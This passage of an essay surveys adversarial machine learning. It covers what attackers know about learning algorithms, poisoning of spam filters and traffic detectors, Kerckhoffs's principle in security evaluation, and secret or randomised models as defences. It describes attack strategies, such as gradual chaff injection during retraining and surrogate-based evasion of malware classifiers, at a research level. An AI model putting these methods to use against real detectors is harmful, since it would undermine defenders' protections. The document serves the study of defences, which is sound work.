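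The SpamBayes attacks all targeted the same algorithm but varied in how much the attacker knew about the victim's mail. If he knows only that the victim reads English, he has to include the whole dictionary in his emails. If he wants to stop one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, he can send much shorter emails containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tested this focused attack on 20 target messages, with 300 attack emails each time. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With better information, he could keep a target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

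In their study of network traffic, Huang and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew about the data. The attacker knows that the detector uses principal component analysis, which learns the directions in which traffic on the network's 54 links normally varies most. Before flooding a target with traffic, he adds junk traffic (chaff) for a week along the route he plans to use. Traffic on that route then varies so much during training that the detector treats large swings there as normal.

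They considered an attacker who adds chaff at random, one who can see the current traffic where he enters the network, and one who can see all traffic everywhere, including future traffic. The second attacker escaped detection 28% of the time when his chaff raised the average traffic on the links by 10%. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. The difference of about 24 points is the effect of the whole attack, and only a comparison with the attacker who adds chaff at random would show how much of it came from seeing the traffic.

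Knowing the training procedure also helped. If the operator retrains the detector every week, the attacker can start with very little chaff and add more each week. The operator removes any traffic that the current detector flags, but a small increase goes unnoticed and becomes part of the next week's training data. When the attacker increased the chaff by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. An attacker who knew about principal component analysis but not about the weekly retraining could not have planned this.

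This knowledge isn't much use to an attacker who can't change the right inputs. StingRay also targeted the program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker knew everything about the program but could influence only the features that came from Twitter, and he succeeded in 6% of attempts. Against the predictor of data breaches, he succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another where he had less control over the features.

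### What certainty is worth

A rough calculation can combine the chance of guessing the algorithm with the cost of being wrong. Take again the invented task for which 70% of systems use boosted trees, 20% a neural network and 10% a linear model. An attacker who knows only these shares designs his attack for boosted trees. Suppose it works 90% of the time on boosted trees, 60% on neural networks and 30% on linear models. His overall chance of success is

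0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.78

If the attacker knew which of the three algorithms was in use and could design an attack that worked 90% of the time against any of them, that knowledge would raise his success rate by 12 percentage points.

All of this gain comes from the 30% of systems that don't use boosted trees. Even if his attack never worked on them, certainty would add only 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percentage points. If the three algorithms were equally common, the same attack would succeed only 60% of the time, and certainty would add 30 points. So an attacker gains less from confirming the algorithm when it is easier to predict.

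The most likely algorithm isn't always the best one to design an attack for. Suppose that an attack designed for a linear model worked 90% of the time on linear models and 80% of the time on each of the other two. It would succeed 81% of the time overall (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8), which is better than the 78% from designing for the most likely algorithm, even though linear models are the rarest of the three. Knowing the algorithm for certain would then raise the success rate by only nine points, to 90%.

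Confirming the algorithm also takes effort. If knowing it raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, a criminal who planned ten fraudulent card payments would gain about one extra success. He would have no reason to attempt a hundred payments first just to identify the bank's algorithm. Someone who planned to use the same attack thousands of times might find it worthwhile.

If failed attempts have no consequences, an attacker can prepare one version of the attack for each algorithm and try them in turn. One version will suit the target, so he will succeed at least 90% of the time without learning which algorithm it uses. Knowing the algorithm would only save him a few attempts. A spammer with a test account is roughly in this position. A poisoner may have to wait until the next retraining to find out whether his planted messages worked, so he has more reason to identify the algorithm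 first.

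## The case for assuming the algorithm is known in security evaluations

Anyone who tests a learning system against attack has to decide what the simulated attacker knows, even though defenders can rarely find out how much real attackers know. Many researchers assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they often justify this with an argument from cryptography.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

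In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had given armies many more messages to protect, and an enemy could capture their codebooks on the battlefield. His second rule was that a cipher must not require secrecy, so that it would do no harm if the enemy captured it. His third rule was that correspondents must be able to remember the key, the short secret that sets up the cipher for them, without notes and change it whenever they liked.

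Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the modern form of the second rule, only the key may be secret. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". This is advice to designers, not a claim about any particular enemy. Officials at a US government computer security centre reportedly assumed that the first unit of every new device went to the Kremlin, which was useful to assume whether or not it was true.

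It makes sense to rely only on the secrecy of the key, because an exposed key is easier to replace than an exposed cipher. Two correspondents can agree on a new key in minutes, but replacing a cipher that a whole army uses might take years.

### The argument for learning systems

Applied to machine learning, the argument has three premises:

1. A defender can't rely on keeping the learning algorithm secret.
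2. Once attackers know the algorithm, making it secret again is costly.
3. A system that withstands an attacker who knows the algorithm also withstands the same attacker without that knowledge.

If all three are true, a defender should evaluate the system as if the attacker knew the algorithm. A good result will then remain valid if an attacker learns the algorithm later.

The predictability of many algorithm choices supports the first premise, as does what builders publish. Papernot (2018) adds in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that secrecy may be temporary, because an insider could leak a model, or someone who owns a device that runs it could recover it from the software.

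Researchers who use the argument differ on how much else to assume the attacker knows. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov apply Kerckhoffs's principle to the algorithm and also assume that the attacker knows the trained model at every moment. Their reason for the second assumption is that the detector learns what normal network traffic looks like, so an attacker who eavesdrops on the same application can collect nearly the same traffic and work out nearly the same model. This reason wouldn't apply to a bank's fraud model, because outsiders can't watch the bank's payments.

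Huang and colleagues think designers should assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the encryption algorithm. But they warn that it may be "overly pessimistic" to assume the attacker also has all the features and training data, which would be enough to rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack. They find it more reasonable to assume limited knowledge of the data, since organisations often protect it separately. They argue that security shouldn't depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, which still allows it to depend on realistic ones.

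Biggio and colleagues are mainly concerned about false reassurance. A classifier may look more secure if the simulated attacker doesn't know the algorithm, but this extra security lasts only while the algorithm stays secret. They warn that relying on secrets without good reason can lead to unforeseen, catastrophic vulnerabilities. They accept some secrets, but want designers to justify each one.

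Some researchers assume full knowledge without making a security argument for it. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, call it "a strong assumption" and a starting point for understanding optimal attacks. They don't mention Kerckhoffs or suggest that real attackers have this knowledge. They need the assumption because their method calculates the best poisoning attack from the exact quantity that the learner minimises.

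One of their examples uses records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the records falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If his effort is the sum of the squared changes to the records, the best attack alters every record slightly. If it is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack makes one large change to the record at the end of the series. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts facing the second kind of attacker check extreme records first. A defender can use this advice without believing that real attackers solve the same optimisation problem.

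### Looking for a key

In cryptography, a good key is short, random and easy to replace. A learning algorithm is much too predictable to serve as one. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for an attacker to try. In the earlier invented task with three algorithm families, the attacker's uncertainty was only 1.16 bits, or 4.48 bits if he also had to name the architecture.

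The algorithm is also harder to replace, though how much harder depends on the model. A company that has built its product around one large pretrained network may need months to move to another design. A bank might need only an afternoon to replace its boosted trees with a random forest trained on the same table, but it would still have to check the new model's errors before letting it decline payments. The second premise is therefore weaker for small models. Even so, the bank would have only a short list of suitable algorithms, so the attacker could guess again.

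Training data is a better candidate for secrecy because it is often private and contains far more information than an attacker could guess. But an attack may need only similar data, which an outsider can often collect. Attackers who used substitute files against the PDF classifier PDFrate still lowered its scores to around a third. Some attackers supply part of the training data themselves, as spammers do when they send mail to a filter that learns from it. And if the data leaks, the owner can't easily replace it, since a bank, for example, has only one payment history.

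The trained parameters are easier to replace, since the owner can retrain the model, but an attacker doesn't need to know them exactly. Decrypting a message with one wrong digit in the key produces nonsense, whereas an attack designed for slightly wrong weights may work well. An attack designed for last month's spam filter may also work after retraining, because attacks often transfer between models. A model's answers also reveal information about its parameters, as the earlier calculation of a filter's weights from three probabilities showed. Cryptographers design ciphers to prevent this kind of leak.

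A secret random seed comes closest to a cryptographic key because it is short and random, and replacing it takes one new training run. But Huang and colleagues note that it is useful only if it changes the result, and many random starting points may lead to the same decision function. They knew of no strong security guarantee from this kind of randomness.

None of these components works like a key, so the analogy doesn't determine how much the simulated attacker should know. A strict reading would give him everything, making him the all-knowing attacker that Huang and colleagues consider too pessimistic. They instead ask whether each component can realistically stay secret. Their approach gives a better argument for assuming the attacker knows the algorithm, because it rests on evidence about algorithms.

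### Security without a secret

Some learning systems can resist an attacker who knows everything about them. Kloft and Laskov's detector calculates the average **c** of recent traffic and flags any new point more than a distance *r* from it. An attacker who poisons the data tries to drag this average towards an attack that the detector currently flags, until the attack looks normal. Because he knows **c** and *r*, he can place each planted point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of his attack.

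In one version of the detector, each new point moves the average towards itself by 1/*n* of the distance between them, where *n* is the number of points in the detector's memory. A point planted at the edge, a distance *r* from the average, therefore moves the average by *r*/*n*. With *n* at 1,000, an attacker who controlled all the traffic could move it by *r*/2 with 500 points, so the detector fails against this attacker.

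The result changes if he controls only a fraction *ν* of the traffic, because ordinary traffic pulls the average back. Suppose the average has moved by *D* times the distance *r*. The two pulls balance, on average, when

*ν* × *r* = (1 − *ν*) × *D* × *r*, so *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the average by only about 5% of *r*, however long he continues. If his attack lies at 1.5 times the permitted distance, he needs a *D* of 0.5, which requires controlling a third of all traffic. This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* also analyses a more realistic case, in which the detector sometimes raises false alarms and the attacker must avoid causing too many.

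The protection comes from the limit on the attacker's share of the traffic, so publishing the algorithm doesn't weaken it. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system reveals, provides a similar guarantee. Papernot notes that this guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Most classifiers have no comparable guarantee, so a defender has to test them with simulated attacks.

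### Does a stronger attacker cover the weaker ones?

The third premise sounds obviously true, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can always ignore what he knows and act like one who doesn't. His best attack must therefore be at least as good. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, make this precise for poisoning. They look for the worst result of

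choose *D̃* from *T*(*D*) to maximise *J*(*M*(*D̃*))

where *D* is the original training data, *T*(*D*) contains every altered version that the attacker could produce, *M* is the training procedure and *J* measures the damage to the trained model. The set *T*(*D*) depends on what the attacker can change, and his knowledge affects only which version he picks. An attacker who picks blindly may be lucky enough to find the worst one, but he can't do more damage than that. The maximum therefore covers every attacker with the same access to the data.

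Finding this maximum exactly takes a lot of computation. Sosnin and colleagues did it only for models with a single linear layer, trained on at most 320 examples. On a dataset of 100 points, their program could identify the worst attack and prove it was the worst within an hour if the attacker changed up to five labels. With six or more, it gave an upper limit on the damage, not the exact maximum. The guarantee also applies to only one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data, so a model trained with a different seed needs a new calculation.

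In most evaluations, researchers can't consider every possible attack, so they try a few methods and report the damage. The third premise may then fail, because the informed attacker in the test might not use his best attack. In the PDFrate experiments, the simulated attacker who knew the algorithm did worse than one who didn't, because the researchers had switched to a less effective method.

Papernot describes a more misleading case called gradient masking. A common defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. This can leave the network with gradients that no longer point towards its weaknesses. An attacker who knows every parameter and follows these gradients makes little progress, while one who designs altered images on a different network and uses them against this one does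 more damage. A defender who tested only the first attack would conclude that the network was secure.

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a guide for researchers, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, partly in response to defences that had failed soon after publication. They advised researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to design attacks specifically against it. Assuming the attacker knows the algorithm achieves little if the tester then runs a standard attack that doesn't make good use of that knowledge. A thorough tester also runs attacks that don't need this knowledge, and judges the system by whichever attack does the most damage.

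### The cost of being too pessimistic

If a system fails against an informed attacker, it may still work well in practice. Suppose a mail provider is choosing between two filters. Filter A lets through 10% of the spam from senders who don't know its algorithm and 60% of the spam from those who do. For filter B, the figures are 20% and 40%. If a fraction *q* of the spam comes from informed senders, the filters let through

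A: 0.1 + 0.5*q*
B: 0.2 + 0.2*q*

Filter B is better only if *q* is above one third. If 5% of the spam came from informed senders, A would let through 12.5% of all spam and B 21%. A provider that tested only against informed senders would choose B, and its customers would get about two thirds more spam than with A.

However, the provider doesn't control *q*. One spammer who understands filter A could sell his method to others, and if *q* rose to 60%, A would let through 40% of the spam and B only 32%. The provider's choice should therefore depend on how quickly it could switch filters. If it could switch within a day, it could use A and watch for a change in the spam, but if switching took a year, B might be safer. The provider needs both sets of figures to decide, so the objection justifies adding tests with less informed attackers but not leaving out the informed one.

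Defending against informed attackers can also make a system less accurate in ordinary use. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* describes an Android malware detector that limits how much weight any one feature can have, so that the attacker has to change more of them. To choose the limits, the developer maximises

*A* + *λS*

where *A* is accuracy without attacks, *S* is a measure of security under simulated attacks, and *λ* sets how much security matters. The study calculates *S* for an attacker with perfect knowledge.

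Suppose an ordinary detector has 98% accuracy and 40% security, while a hardened one has 95% and 70%. The hardened detector is the better choice if *λ* is above 0.1, because it gains 30 points of security and loses only three points of accuracy. Now suppose that, against an attacker who knows the algorithm but not the parameters, security is 75% for the ordinary detector and 80% for the hardened one. The hardened detector now gains only five points of security, so it is the better choice only if *λ* is above 0.6. A developer who set *λ* at 0.3 would choose the hardened detector in the first case and the ordinary one in the second. For an app store that checks 10,000 apps a day, the three-point difference in accuracy means 300 more mistakes a day with the hardened detector.

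These numbers are invented, and the loss can be smaller. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* reports that its method only slightly worsened detection when there was no attack. The example also shows that assuming the attacker knows the parameters can distort a decision even if assuming they know the algorithm would not. This is a reason to keep the two assumptions separate, as Huang and colleagues do.

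Hardening a system also costs money. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson's point that no real system is perfectly secure, so people have to balance the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from an attack. Papernot's own example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Making the puzzles harder for machine learning helps little if an attacker can cheaply pay people to solve them. A bank might also spend heavily to protect its fraud model from gradient attacks, while criminals get around it by phoning customers and asking for their passwords.

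This objection applies more to paying for defences than to testing. The bank already has its own algorithm, so simulating an informed attacker takes fairly little work. Simulating an uninformed one often takes more, because the bank has to decide which wrong algorithms he might plausibly choose and train a surrogate with each. The bank doesn't have to fix every weakness that the informed test reveals.

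Pessimistic assumptions may also affect which problems researchers study. According to Papernot, early work on evasion considered what an attack requires of the attacker, but most later work did not. He thinks this is probably because interest in image classifiers surged, and anyone can alter an image almost instantly and in any way they like. Changing an attack on a computer network can be much harder. If researchers ignore these demands, they may spend years on attacks that criminals wouldn't find worthwhile.

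However, a researcher can assume the attacker knows the algorithm and still measure how difficult the attack is. Lowd and Meek did this in 2005 by counting the spammer's queries and measuring how much the spammer lost by departing from the ideal message. The objection is stronger against studies that assume perfect knowledge, unlimited queries and no penalty for changes all at once.

### Stating and varying the assumption

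A defender can avoid most of these problems by testing at several levels of knowledge. Biggio and colleagues make this the last step of their evaluation procedure, after the tester has defined the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities and simulated his best attack. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* is a good model because it sets out five scenarios for the same malware detector:

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | What he does |
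|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | Nothing | Uses the malware unchanged |
| Obfuscation | Nothing | Runs the malware through a commercial tool that disguises code |
| Mimicry | The features, plus data he has collected himself | Makes the malware resemble harmless apps |
| Limited knowledge | The same, plus the learning algorithm | Trains a surrogate and attacks it |
| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the parameters | Attacks the detector's real weights |

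The mimicry and limited-knowledge scenarios differ only in whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm, so comparing their results gives an estimate of how much that knowledge helps him. The estimate depends on what he uses in place of the algorithm when he doesn't know it. In the mimicry scenario, he gives each feature a weight equal to its frequency in malware minus its frequency in harmless apps. If he used a better substitute, knowing the real algorithm would help him less.

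Suppose the attacks succeed 30% of the time with mimicry, 34% when the attacker knows the algorithm and 80% when the attacker also knows the parameters. The developer could then publish the algorithm with little risk but should guard the parameters. If the figures were 30%, 75% and 80%, the detector's security would depend heavily on hiding the algorithm, and the developer would need a good reason to think that attackers couldn't guess it. An evaluation that tested only perfect knowledge would report 80% in both cases.

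The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are too vague for this kind of reporting. Slides by Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the current NIST taxonomy, divide that knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box, but "grey-box" is as ambiguous as "black-box". Listing each component and marking whether the attacker has it is clearer.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) proposes a more formal way to do this, based on the games that cryptographers use to define security. Each game comes with a list of flags for what the attacker may see or change. In one example he sees the trained model and chooses the prompt, but has no influence on the training data. The paper measures his success by

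advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − *p*)

where 1 − *p* is the chance of an invalid answer even without a malicious user. If a chatbot gives invalid answers to 10% of ordinary questions and 35% of the attacker's, his advantage is 25 percentage points. Researchers who evaluate classifiers could use the same subtraction to avoid counting a system's ordinary errors as successful attacks.

Sosnin and colleagues also state that their attacker knows the training data, architecture, hyperparameters, starting parameters and data order, and can follow the parameters throughout training. The only justification they give is that four earlier papers made the same assumptions. This makes the results easier to compare, but it doesn't explain how an outsider would learn the random starting parameters. He probably wouldn't, and the assumption is probably there to produce an upper limit on the damage.

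An evaluation should give a reason for each thing it assumes the attacker knows. If a vendor advertises which algorithm its malware detector uses, the tester can present the limited-knowledge result as a realistic threat. If the tester gives the attacker the model's parameters only to find the worst case, a customer shouldn't read a resulting 80% evasion rate as the share of malware that will get through in practice.

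## Hiding or varying the algorithm as a defence

If attackers can guess the learning algorithm because most builders choose the same one, a defender could try to be less predictable by using an uncommon algorithm, keeping its choice secret, or choosing at random among several. A defender can combine these measures, but each has drawbacks.

### Choosing an unusual algorithm

An unusual algorithm makes the attacker's first guess wrong, but this protects the system only if attacks designed for the common algorithm work badly on the unusual one. A bank that replaced its boosted trees with a rarer way of combining decision trees might gain very little, because the same altered payments could fool both. A very different algorithm would protect it better, but other banks often have a good reason not to use it.

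A loss of accuracy affects every input, whereas the protection only matters when someone attacks. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, and criminals have designed 200 of them to fool its fraud model. An unusual algorithm that cuts their success rate from 60% to 40% stops 40 more of these payments. If it also wrongly declines one more genuine payment in a thousand, the bank makes about 1,000 extra mistakes a day. A missed fraud would have to cost the bank 25 times as much as a wrongly declined payment for the change to break even.

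The loss of accuracy may be much smaller for tables of payments, where several kinds of algorithm are about equally accurate. For images and text, avoiding the common designs also means giving up their pretrained models. Fewer programmers will know how to maintain a system that uses a rare algorithm, and fewer outsiders will have looked for its weaknesses. Most published attacks target deep networks, so there will be fewer ready-made tools for attacking a rare algorithm and fewer ready-made tests for the bank to run on it.

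An attacker who finds out which unusual algorithm the bank uses can train a surrogate of the same kind, which removes most of the protection.

### Keeping the choice secret

Keeping the algorithm secret doesn't reduce accuracy, since the defender can still use whichever algorithm works best. But customers and independent researchers can't check a system they know nothing about, and staff and suppliers have to keep the secret for as long as the system is in use.

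Gmail's file-type classifier, Magika, shows how much secrecy can add to a defence. Google originally ran Magika in Gmail with the same parameters it had published. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that changing 13 bytes of a file, without breaking it, made Magika mistake its type in 90% of cases. Gmail could then send malware to the wrong scanner.

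They also tested what would happen if Google retrained the network and kept the new parameters secret. When changing ten bytes, an attacker succeeded 90% of the time with the real parameters and 35% of the time with one surrogate he had trained using the same architecture. He could make up much of the difference by training several surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Keeping the architecture secret made the attack even harder, although a varied set of surrogates still helped.

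Google has since deployed a stronger defence, against which even a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues assumed that this attacker knew the training algorithm and lacked only the random choices and other secrets used in training. Google can therefore publish the algorithm and still benefit from keeping those secrets, and it can retrain the network if they leak.

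### The study of 181 models

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) measured the value of a much smaller secret, namely whether the defender has protected its model against altered images. They call a model with such protection "defended", for example one that has had adversarial training.

The researchers collected 181 public image classifiers, 92 undefended and 89 defended. They used 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some of the models sort small pictures into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and the others sort larger pictures into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). In each of nine attacks, the researchers used a surrogate to make small changes to pictures, then tried the changed pictures on the targets. The attacker could not query a target first.

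The table gives the average percentage of pictures that the targets misclassified. It combines figures from the 2025 paper and the short version that Fenaux and colleagues published in 2026.

| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
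| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. The difference was very large for undefended targets and much smaller for defended ones. Against defended ImageNet models, though, two of the weakest attacks worked slightly better with an undefended surrogate. Unusually, the LGV attack worked well on undefended CIFAR-10 models even with a defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that this is because LGV trains the surrogate further before using it, which may undo the defence.

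The attacker didn't need to match the strength of the defence. The researchers tried ten defended surrogates, from the least to the most robust, and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and its success against other defended models. But ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate link.

The defender in this study kept secret only whether its model was defended, which is at most one bit of information. The attacker already knew the task and that the target was an image network, and used surrogates typically trained on the same data as the target. Whether or not the defender disclosed that its model was defended, the attacker didn't know the architecture or the particular defence. The results therefore don't show what a defender would gain by hiding its architecture, let alone its algorithm family. To test the effect of hiding the family, the researchers would have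 needed targets from several families, such as linear models and tree ensembles, and attackers who sometimes chose the wrong family.

They also found that earlier tests had made defended models look safer than they were, because the simulated attackers used only undefended surrogates. The best of the nine attacks made defended CIFAR-10 models misclassify 16.9% of pictures when it used an undefended surrogate, but 29.5% when it used a defended one. A real attacker could get this improvement without knowing the secret, just by making the reasonable guess that the model is defended.

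### Choosing at random

A defender that always uses its best model is predictable even if it never reveals its choice. Choosing at random avoids this. The attacker may know which algorithms the defender uses and how often it uses each, but the random draw is secret, like a cryptographic key, so he doesn't know which one will process his input.

Imagine a bank that can use boosted trees or a neural network to check payments. A criminal can design his payment to fool one or the other, with these chances of success:

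| | Bank uses trees | Bank uses the network |
|---|---|---|
| Attack designed for trees | 80% | 20% |
| Attack designed for the network | 20% | 80% |

Suppose a bank has two models, and an attack designed for one succeeds 80% of the time against that model and 20% of the time against the other. A criminal who knows which model the bank is using can succeed 80% of the time. If the bank instead chooses the model for each payment by tossing a fair coin, either attack succeeds 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of the time, even if the criminal knows the coin is fair.

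The gain depends on how badly the attacks transfer. If each attack worked 70% of the time on the other model, the coin toss would lower the criminal's success rate from 80% to 75%. If each worked equally well on both models, the coin toss would not lower it at all. The criminal might also find one attack that suits both models. If it worked 60% of the time on each, he would use it and have the same chance of success whichever model he faced.

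Mixing can also fail because one model is much weaker. Suppose the attack designed for the trees now works on them only 50% of the time, while the other attack's success rates stay the same. Occasionally switching to the network makes the first attack less effective only if it works less than 50% of the time on the network. If it works 30% of the time there, the bank should use the trees five times in eight, which lowers the criminal's success rate to 42.5% whichever attack he chooses. If it works 55% of the time there, the bank should always use the trees.

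Fenaux and colleagues analysed their own results as a game of this kind, in which the defender chooses a defended or an undefended model and the attacker chooses a surrogate. For an attack called VNI-FGSM, the error rates on ImageNet were:

| | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

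A defender that announces its choice does best with a defended model, on which the attacker causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender instead keeps its choice secret and uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker can cause an error rate of at most 36.07% with either surrogate. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or 17 of the 5,000 test pictures. On CIFAR-10, the same attack with a defended surrogate caused slightly more errors on undefended models (29.82%) than on defended ones (29.47%), so secretly mixing the two didn't help.

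Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of nine attacks and two datasets, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks as well as the surrogate, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can damage security, which is true in their game, but the damage is tiny.

The game also requires the transparent defender to commit to one model. A defender that published its list of models and the odds of choosing each, but not which model it drew each time, would do just as well as the secretive one, because knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker when they are optimal. These results therefore support choosing a model at random more than they support hiding the method.

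Real attackers have more than two options. *PubDef* (2023) describes an attacker who picks one of several public models as a surrogate, and a defender who trains a separate model to resist attacks from each. The attacker's choices can be predictable too, and a defender can use this without hiding anything.

### What secret randomness can guarantee

Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that they knew of no strong guarantees from secret randomness. Researchers have since proved several results, mostly about image classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against the worst attack. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that the game between attacker and defender always has at least an approximate equilibrium when both can choose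 at random.

These proofs don't guarantee that a particular mixture will work. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag broke the defence that the 2020 paper proposed. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), they worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. They assumed an attacker who has complete knowledge of both classifiers and knows the probability of each being picked, but doesn't know which one will be.

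Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the shares of pictures on which he can fool each classifier by itself. Let *P* be the share on which he can fool either one, but not both with the same change. Mixing helps only if

*P* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|

and the best mixture is then a fair coin toss, which lowers his success rate to (*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *P*)/2. If he can fool the classifiers on 50% and 55% of pictures, and *P* is 20%, the coin toss lowers his success rate to 42.5%. If *P* is only 4%, the defender should always use the better classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that *P* is hard to make large in practice because attacks transfer.

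In experiments on CIFAR-10, a small network trained to resist attacks classified 42.0% of attacked pictures correctly. Choosing randomly among five networks that differed only in their random starting points raised this to 45.8%, and using five networks trained to complement each other raised it to 47.4%. Five equally robust networks could in theory reduce the attacker's success rate from 58% to about 12%, but the complementary networks reduced it only to 53%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 73.2% to 76.3%. Each picture goes to only one network, so classifying it takes no more computation than before, but the defender has to train and store five networks.

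The result assumes that the attacker can't influence the draw. If a mail provider chose its filter according to the wording of the message, a spammer could reword his message until it reached the weaker filter. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the system draws again each time, an attack that works half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. If the system draws once and keeps the result, the attacker may be able to work it out from queries.

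A defender can limit what queries reveal by regularly replacing its models, an approach called moving target defence. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes this for networks that detect falsified measurements in a power grid. The operator keeps a pool of different networks and periodically renews it, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Each new network must be accurate on ordinary measurements to avoid more false alarms, so each renewal requires more training and testing. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) describes several ways to vary the pool. For example, MTDeep mixes architectures, while fMTD randomly changes one base model and combines the resulting models' outputs by voting.

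*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) proposes a defence that comes closer to using a real key. Suppose a system has to recognise ten kinds of object. The defender trains 500 classifiers. For each one, the defender tosses a coin for every kind to put it in one of two groups, then trains the classifier to tell the groups apart. Each kind therefore has its own row of 500 coin tosses. To classify a new picture, the system collects the 500 answers and finds the kind whose row matches them best. It gives no answer if even the best match differs in more than a fraction *r* of the places. The attacker can know the training data and the learning algorithm, but not the 5,000 coin tosses.

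If there are *M* classifiers, and any change the attacker makes fails to fool at least a share *δ* of such random classifiers, his chance of success is less than

*e*^(−2*M*(*δ*/2 − *r*)²)

With *M* at 500, *r* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.4, this is about 1 in 22,000. But if *δ* is 0.2, the exponent is zero and there is no guarantee.

The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about *δ* that Shi and colleagues tested but did not prove. It held for most pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, but many pictures were vulnerable when the attacker tried to get them classified as frogs. The proof also covers only an attacker who chooses all queries before seeing any answers, although the system did well in experiments with ten rounds of queries. Training the classifiers to resist attacks would make them less accurate on ordinary pictures, which would require a larger *r* and weaken the guarantee. The method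 wouldn't suit a spam filter, which has only two classes and so no others to assign at random.

### Whether obscurity is worth having

"Security by obscurity" is the idea that hiding how a system works protects it. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" and What They Mean for Transparent AI*, security researchers have opposed it for decades, despite pressure from industry. Secrets can leak, and a company that relies on them may never fix the weaknesses they hide.

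Fenaux and colleagues accept that obscurity is often considered insufficient on its own, but argue that it can still help. Nasr and colleagues discuss defences in general, and think that since nobody has found a complete defence against altered inputs, a defender should make the classifier hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system.

These views are compatible if the system is reasonably secure without the secret. Secrecy can then delay some attackers, and a leak does limited harm. The disagreement is about whether this delay is worth the loss of outside scrutiny, which depends on what the defender hides.

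Hiding the algorithm family usually delays an attacker only briefly. If a bank hides its use of boosted trees, an attacker might have to train three or four surrogates instead of one, which takes little time on a table of payments. Imitating Magika would take far more effort. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files to train their surrogates for it. But an attacker would need most of that effort even if he knew the algorithm, because it goes into imitating the trained model.

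The amount of scrutiny a defender loses through secrecy is harder to estimate. Magika's developers published it and invited outsiders to look for adversarial examples, and the attack on Gmail led to a better defence. However, the attackers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, so Google could have arranged the same test without publishing anything. A smaller company without such experts would lose more by keeping its algorithm secret, because it depends more on outsiders to find its mistakes.
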